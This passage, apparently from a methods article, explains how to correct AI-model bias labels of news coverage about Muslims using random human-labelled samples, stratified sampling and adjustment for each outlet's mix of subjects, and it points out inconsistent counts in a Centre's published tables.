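The two newspapers are equally biased, but the first looks 1.7 times as biased as the second before the correction and 2.7 times as biased after it. The correction makes this comparison worse because the formula subtracts too few false alarms from the first newspaper and too many from the second. Researchers who want to rank outlets need to measure the judge's errors separately for each one. Neither the British nor the American study reports error figures by outlet.

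### Combining human and model labels

A safer method is to have people label a random sample from each outlet and use the difference between their labels and the model's to correct the total:

real share = share the model flags in all texts + (share people flag in the sample − share the model flags in the sample)

Suppose a model flags 3% of a newspaper's paragraphs. In a random sample of 2,000 paragraphs from that newspaper, the model flags 60 (3%) and people flag 40 (2%). The model's rate is one percentage point too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole newspaper is 3% − 1% = 2%. Researchers don't need to assume anything about the model's accuracy, because they use the sample to measure its errors for that newspaper. Statisticians have developed more efficient versions of this method, including prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning.

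The model's labels don't always make an estimate much more precise. In this example, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, the same as if the researchers had used only the 2,000 human labels, because the model's mistakes are as common as the bias it is supposed to find.

Researchers can still use the model to choose which paragraphs people read. They could have people label 200 flagged paragraphs and 1,800 unflagged ones, then weight each group by its share of the newspaper's paragraphs. If the model's accuracy is the same as before, the margin of error falls to about 0.4 points for the same amount of human work. Most of the sample should come from the unflagged paragraphs, because there are so many of them that even rare misses can noticeably change the estimate.

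Combining the labels saves much more work when bias is common. Suppose 45% of an outlet's articles are biased by the chosen definition, and the model's label matches the human label for 95% of articles. With 100 human labels, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points if researchers use only those labels and about 4 if they also use the model's. A sample of 100 articles from each of the 30 British outlets would require at most 3,000 human labels. That is a lot of reading, but manageable for an organisation that wants regulators to act on its results.

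The sample must be random, or at least the researchers must know how likely each text was to be chosen. The people who label it should see neither the model's answers nor the name of the outlet. Even then, these methods only correct the model's results to match human labelling. If the labellers follow a rule that counts every negative story as a mark against the newspaper, the corrected total will count those stories the same way.

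### Comparing outlets with different subjects

Even perfect scores can be misleading if two outlets cover subjects in different proportions. Two newspapers might both have a bias rate of 60% in stories about terrorism and 10% in stories about sport. If terrorism made up 20% of the first newspaper's stories about Muslims and 70% of the second's, and sport made up the rest, their overall rates would be 20% and 45%. The second newspaper would look more than twice as biased, although both treat each subject the same way.

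The Centre reports that bias rates fall sharply when the media cover Muslims in sport, entertainment or everyday life, so an outlet's mix of subjects could have a large effect on its bias rate. The Centre argues that subject alone can't explain the gaps between outlets, but it doesn't publish each outlet's bias rates by subject. Its table of subjects also has errors. The Centre gave each article one main theme, yet the figures for GB News add up to 1,766 articles when the outlet had only 1,446 in total. For Christian Today UK, the table lists 51 articles on conflict and terrorism, although the study included only 38 articles from that outlet.

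With reliable data, researchers could calculate a rate for each subject and then apply the same mix of subjects to every outlet. In the example, both newspapers would have the same rate. But this adjustment also removes differences in which subjects outlets cover, and critics of the press care about those differences. A newspaper that writes about Muslims almost only in connection with terrorism may give its readers a distorted picture even if every article is fair. Researchers should therefore publish the mix of subjects next to the adjusted rate, so that readers can see whether outlets differ in what they cover, how they cover it, or both.
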